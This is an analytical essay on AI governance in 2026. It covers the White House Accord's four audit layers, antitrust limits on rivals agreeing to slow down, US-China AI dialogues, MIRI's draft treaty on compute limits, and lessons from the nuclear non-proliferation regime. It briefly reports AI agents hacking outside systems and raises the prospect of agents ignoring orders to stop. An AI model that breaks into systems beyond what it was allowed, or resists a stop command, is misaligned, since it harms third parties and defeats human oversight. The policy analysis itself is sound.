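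In September 2026, the sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They don't think the public should wait for governments to catch up. They want AI developers to negotiate a common pace of development immediately and let independent third parties verify it, according to a California State Senate press release. Those third parties would need better access than OpenAI's current evaluators have.

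## What agreements between companies and countries can do

In late September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI. A few days later, the leading American developers signed a joint safety accord. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Stronger agreements would need backing in domestic law, and those between countries would also need a way to deal with countries that cheat or don't join.

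### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train or deploy frontier models.

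| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company, through internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| 3 | An external auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
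| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure the company fixes any problems |

These layers address the summer's accidents fairly well. A second team might have noticed the setup mistake behind Anthropic's break-ins before the tests began. The board committee deals with managers who ignore bad news. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (as recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is harder for managers to hide problems from directors who hear directly from the auditors, though directors can ignore warnings too.

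The accord has no penalties and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that skipped its audit would risk only its reputation. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, extra safety work without such a limit achieves much less than a common pace does.

The signatories include all five American companies that were within a year of the frontier in June, but none of the five Chinese ones. Chinese companies sometimes sign such documents, as Z.ai did in Seoul in 2024.

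The people involved disagree about what comes next. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as complete, while Amodei called it "a start". In November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and audits, and restrictions on developing or deploying advanced models that do not meet safety requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. For now, the companies have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards, though American law limits what they can agree on.

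### What rivals may legally agree

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said AI companies can slow down at any time (信報財經新聞, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). He is right that a company can slow down alone, but two companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or to cut output in order to raise prices, regardless of their benefits, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Executives who break the law can go to prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, a prosecutor could call it an agreement to restrict output.

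Companies cannot rely on safety as a defence against antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, which it said protected the public from cheap and dangerous designs. Informal government approval does not make an agreement legal either. In 1940, the court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had acted together to keep petrol prices up, and held that tacit approval by federal officials would not have given them immunity. By the same reasoning, AI companies that agreed to hold back products would not gain immunity by signing the agreement at the White House.

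Many useful kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk because they don't take anything off the market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared safety methods and pooled compute for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information, though few details are public.

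Felstead's list also includes a pause that begins when a model crosses a danger threshold. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop some of its work and tell the others, who would stop similar work until everyone had suitable precautions. Such a pause would reduce racing pressure more than any other form of cooperation, but it is also the most likely to look like a cartel.

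Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case, even one they would win, can deter companies from working together. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. At the end of that year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less official advice.

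Felstead proposes new guidance and legislation modelled on existing frameworks for sharing information and doing joint research. One precedent is a 1984 law on joint research ventures. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of such ventures, and it limits damages to actual losses, instead of triple damages, for ventures that register with the government. But the law was written to help rivals do research together, so it is an awkward model for an agreement to do less research. The Defense Production Act is a closer fit. During the Covid pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate under government supervision, with protection from antitrust claims.

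Companies can also slow down without an antitrust exemption in two ways. They can lobby together for a law limiting the pace of AI development, because the Supreme Court protects joint petitions to the government, and a company that obeys the resulting law is not conspiring. They can also slow down separately while watching one another, because American law generally lets a company match a rival's behaviour if the two have not agreed to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sometimes maintain this restraint, though five would probably find it harder.

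### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

An agreement between governments can cover Chinese developers, and antitrust law does not prevent it. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but regular talks did not follow. On 20 September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed it again during trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent said he hoped the two sides would reach a common view of the main risks, including runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups.

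At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington a few days later, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to AI. The White House had announced that both sides would use Trump's term.

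The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents have already hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not an attack. The channel becomes more useful as the number of developers grows, because more companies will have agents that could cause such an incident.

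But the American and Chinese governments have not publicly settled which incidents would trigger a call or what each side would have to disclose, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer at each end. A call also requires the other side to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

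On 10 November, Bessent said the US and Chinese governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be valuable even without any limit on development. If both countries' testers used similar methods, each government would understand the other's warnings more easily, and a later treaty could build on agreed measurements. Testers would have to be careful, though, because a developer could also use a good test for dangerous abilities to measure its progress towards them.

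Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, which was the meeting's most specific result on AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or be monitored, and they still have to decide which operations count as major (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

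In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action but is weaker in form. Both concern the use of AI in war, so neither would help if a company lost control of a model during training. They could still reduce one danger of racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state falling further behind might let AI make nuclear launch decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating them.

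The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The governments have published little about the exchange on testing that Bessent had promised nine days earlier. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

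### Neither government offers to slow down

Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). In Shenzhen he told leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). But he also said AI had "some bad elements" that people would have to manage carefully.

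The clearest statement that China won't slow down is therefore Trump's, and he had a reason to make it. Chinese leaders say they want international rules. In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on China and the US to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). But Chinese leaders combine these appeals with plans to spread AI more widely, such as Xi's proposal for an open-source community among the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. China has not offered to limit the size of its training runs.

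China's official statements have given more prominence to the risk of losing control of AI. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative mentioned keeping AI under human control in one line among many other principles. A safety framework that Chinese standards officials published in September 2025 made preventing loss of control a separate principle. A year later, Xi raised the subject with Trump in person. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the September talks, in which Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi asked for closer coordination against safety risks and again for AI to stay under human control.

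A government can make such statements without acting on them, and in a one-party state "human control" could also mean control by the party. But if a government says AI must always remain under human control, American negotiators can reasonably ask what its companies do when an agent ignores an order to stop.

Other countries have so far produced general statements. In November, a Chinese official announced that APEC's 21 members had reached an important consensus on AI but gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*). The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding on the countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights and democracy, exempts national defence and does not limit training. The countries with the most influence over frontier development are probably those that supply parts for chips, and they have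 mostly used that influence at the request of the United States.

### A draft treaty that would stop frontier training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, drafted a possible binding treaty in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. The table gives the main limits. The comparisons assume that H100 chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

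| Activity | Rule in the draft | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed | 18 days' work for 16 H100s |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if declared and monitored | Up to five years' work for 16 H100s |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | GPT-4 took about 20 times as much |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned | Six months' work for 16 H100s |
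| Running a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities | Two ordinary AI servers |

Every current frontier developer would have to stop training new frontier models, though people could keep using existing ones. The number of developers would then matter much less than the number of countries that refused to join.

Members would move their larger clusters into declared sites, where inspectors could count the chips and check how they were being used. Members would also track new chips from the factory. Along with the limits, they would ban research towards superintelligence, and use interviews and whistleblower protections to help enforce the ban.

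Members would not supply AI chips to countries outside the agreement. If a country nevertheless seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or travel bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. These measures would also apply to a member that cheated.

Threats of force might deter a small country from starting a secret project. They are much less credible against France or India, which have nuclear weapons, and impossible to use safely against the United States or China. The treaty would have to depend on those last two each believing that superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. If one decided it could control the technology, the other's threat to bomb its data centres could start the war the treaty was supposed to prevent.

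The limits would also become less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, then in three years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than GPT-4 took. The draft would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient and let a technical body revise the limits. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because people can work on better algorithms with a whiteboard and a few chips.

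MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Supporters can answer that an alarming incident could change this quickly, and that governments would then use whatever draft agreement is ready.

### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. All other members agreed not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

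About 190 countries belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, though Israel does not confirm having them. South Sudan, founded in 2011, has not joined either. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared there could be 15 to 25 within about a decade. The treaty only partly explains why the number stayed lower, because American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

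At least five members hid nuclear work from the inspectors:

| Country | What it hid | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly | Inspections after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea | Plutonium it had separated | IAEA analysis of samples in 1992 |
| Iran | An enrichment plant at Natanz | An exile group in 2002 |
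| Libya | Enrichment equipment and a bomb design | Libya's own admission in 2003, after talks with Britain and the United States |
| Syria | A probable reactor | Israeli intelligence, before an air strike in 2007 |

Routine inspections were the main source of discovery only in North Korea. Its government had declared that it separated plutonium once, but the chemistry of the samples showed that it had done so several times. In the other countries, the secret work took place where inspectors had no right or no reason to look. The comparison is unfair to the IAEA in one respect, because nobody can list the programmes that governments never started for fear of inspection.

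Because Iraq had managed to hide its nuclear programme, the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. Most members have accepted it. An AI treaty would need similar powers from the start so that inspectors could look for undeclared data centres.

AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of eight kilograms of separated plutonium, which it treats as enough for a bomb, within about a month. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s could take three days to pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, while one with 1,000 would need a month. Monthly visits would therefore come too late for the larger site, so monitors would have to find it before it started running.

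Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Unlike plutonium, AI can be copied as a file and has everyday civilian uses, such as running a hospital's booking system. However, inspectors can ask an operator to switch off AI chips at once, whereas North Korea kept its plutonium when it left the NPT.

The NPT has also survived several failures because a tenth nuclear state would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, but an agreement to prevent superintelligence may not survive a single failure. If MIRI is right about the danger, a treaty as successful as the NPT would still fail, because the countries that stayed out or cheated would be enough to end the world. If the dangers are smaller or develop more slowly, reducing the number of countries at the frontier from nine to four would help a lot.

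### How many parties an agreement needs

The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves and presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in 1967. France and China, both nuclear powers, joined only in 1992. This history suggests that two governments can write rules for many, and that an agreement can take effect before every country has accepted it. In AI, an agreement between just two governments would cover all ten developers that are within a year of the frontier, provided that each government could control its own companies.

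The economist Scott Barrett has studied why agreements with many parties are hard to sustain, mostly in environmental policy. A simple version of his model has ten equal countries. When a country holds back, it loses 1, and every country, including itself, gains 0.3. If all ten hold back, each gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. But a country that holds back alone has a net loss of 0.7, and a country that doesn't hold back while the others do benefits without losing anything.

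| Countries that hold back | Net gain for each of them | Net gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

The agreement stops growing at four members because a fifth country would get 0.5 by joining but gets 1.2 by staying out. None of the four leaves, because if one did, the other three would have a net loss and give up as well. The ten countries together gain 8 out of a possible 20.

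Suppose instead that two governments each decide for a bloc of five countries. A bloc loses 5 by holding back, but its own members gain 7.5 from it, so each bloc would hold back even if the other did not. This is the best argument that agreement is easier among fewer parties. But it leaves out the advantage of getting ahead, which could tempt even a large bloc to race.

The model also assumes that every act of restraint helps a little. If a single reckless project can cause a global disaster, restraint by nine of ten countries may bring almost no benefit until the tenth joins. A country then gains nothing by free-riding, because staying out destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy. But a single government that underestimates the danger could still stay out and destroy that benefit for everyone.

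An outsider that starts far behind leaves the others some time. The June 2026 capability scores show roughly how long different groups could stop before someone else drew level with them:

| Who stops | Closest developers outside the agreement | Their lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind and Meta | 3–6 months |
| All five American companies | Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI | 6–9 months |
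| All ten American and Chinese developers | Companies elsewhere | Probably more than 12 months |

Developers outside the agreement might take longer to catch up because they could no longer learn from the leaders' new models, but they might also catch up faster by hiring the leaders' researchers. An agreement that covers only the companies in the White House Accord could gain less than about a year, while one that included China could last longer and would give the members time to persuade everyone else to join.

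Countries that supply essential parts can penalize those that stay outside an agreement. In the example with ten countries, all of them would join if the penalty exceeded 0.7. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred members from trading those chemicals with non-members, and every country in the United Nations eventually joined. An AI agreement could restrict trade in chips the same way, since the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control most of the supply chain. A few supplier governments could bind dozens of developers that took no part in the negotiations.

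Nuclear exporters formed a group to coordinate their export controls after India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The controls made nuclear technology harder to get, but Pakistan still bought parts from European companies. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so one country with its own supply could weaken the whole arrangement.

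In AI, that country would be China. Bessent thinks its chip industry is "probably many years behind". If he is right, the current suppliers could still pressure every other country, and China to some extent. Once China can export good AI chips, outsiders could buy from it unless it joined the agreement. If it did join, the US and Chinese governments could cut off almost anyone else.

### Whether agreements protect the leaders

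The NPT let five countries keep the weapons it denied to everyone else. India has long called this discriminatory and gives it as a reason for staying out. The five promised to work towards disarmament but set no deadline, and more than half a century later they all still have nuclear weapons. Countries without frontier developers have reason to expect similar treatment in an AI agreement. Xi appealed to this worry in July, warning that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices".

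Formally, MIRI's draft treats countries more equally than the NPT, because it bans large training runs for all of them. But the United States and China would begin with most of the chips and all the best models. A pause would preserve that lead, and countries such as South Korea would have to give up trying to close it. They would probably demand something in return, such as guaranteed access to existing models or a share of the medical and economic benefits.

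Companies could profit from an agreement in the same way. If nobody is allowed to train a better model, today's leaders can keep selling the ones they have and save billions on research. Even a modest safety rule favours large companies. If audits and the staff to support them cost $50 million a year, a newcomer that spends $500 million a year would use 10% of its budget on them, while the same amount is 0.1% of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. Frontier developers that ask for regulation may sincerely fear their own technology and still gain from keeping out competitors.

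People who want fewer developers may regard this as a benefit, but those who fear concentrated power will see it as the main drawback, especially if the same few companies write the standards at private meetings, as the White House Accord allows. Governments could lessen this drawback by publishing the standards, paying for small companies' audits and ending any pause on a set date unless the members vote to extend it. Exempting small companies from the rules would also help, but only while their models are too weak to be dangerous, so governments would have to revise the exemption as training gets cheaper.
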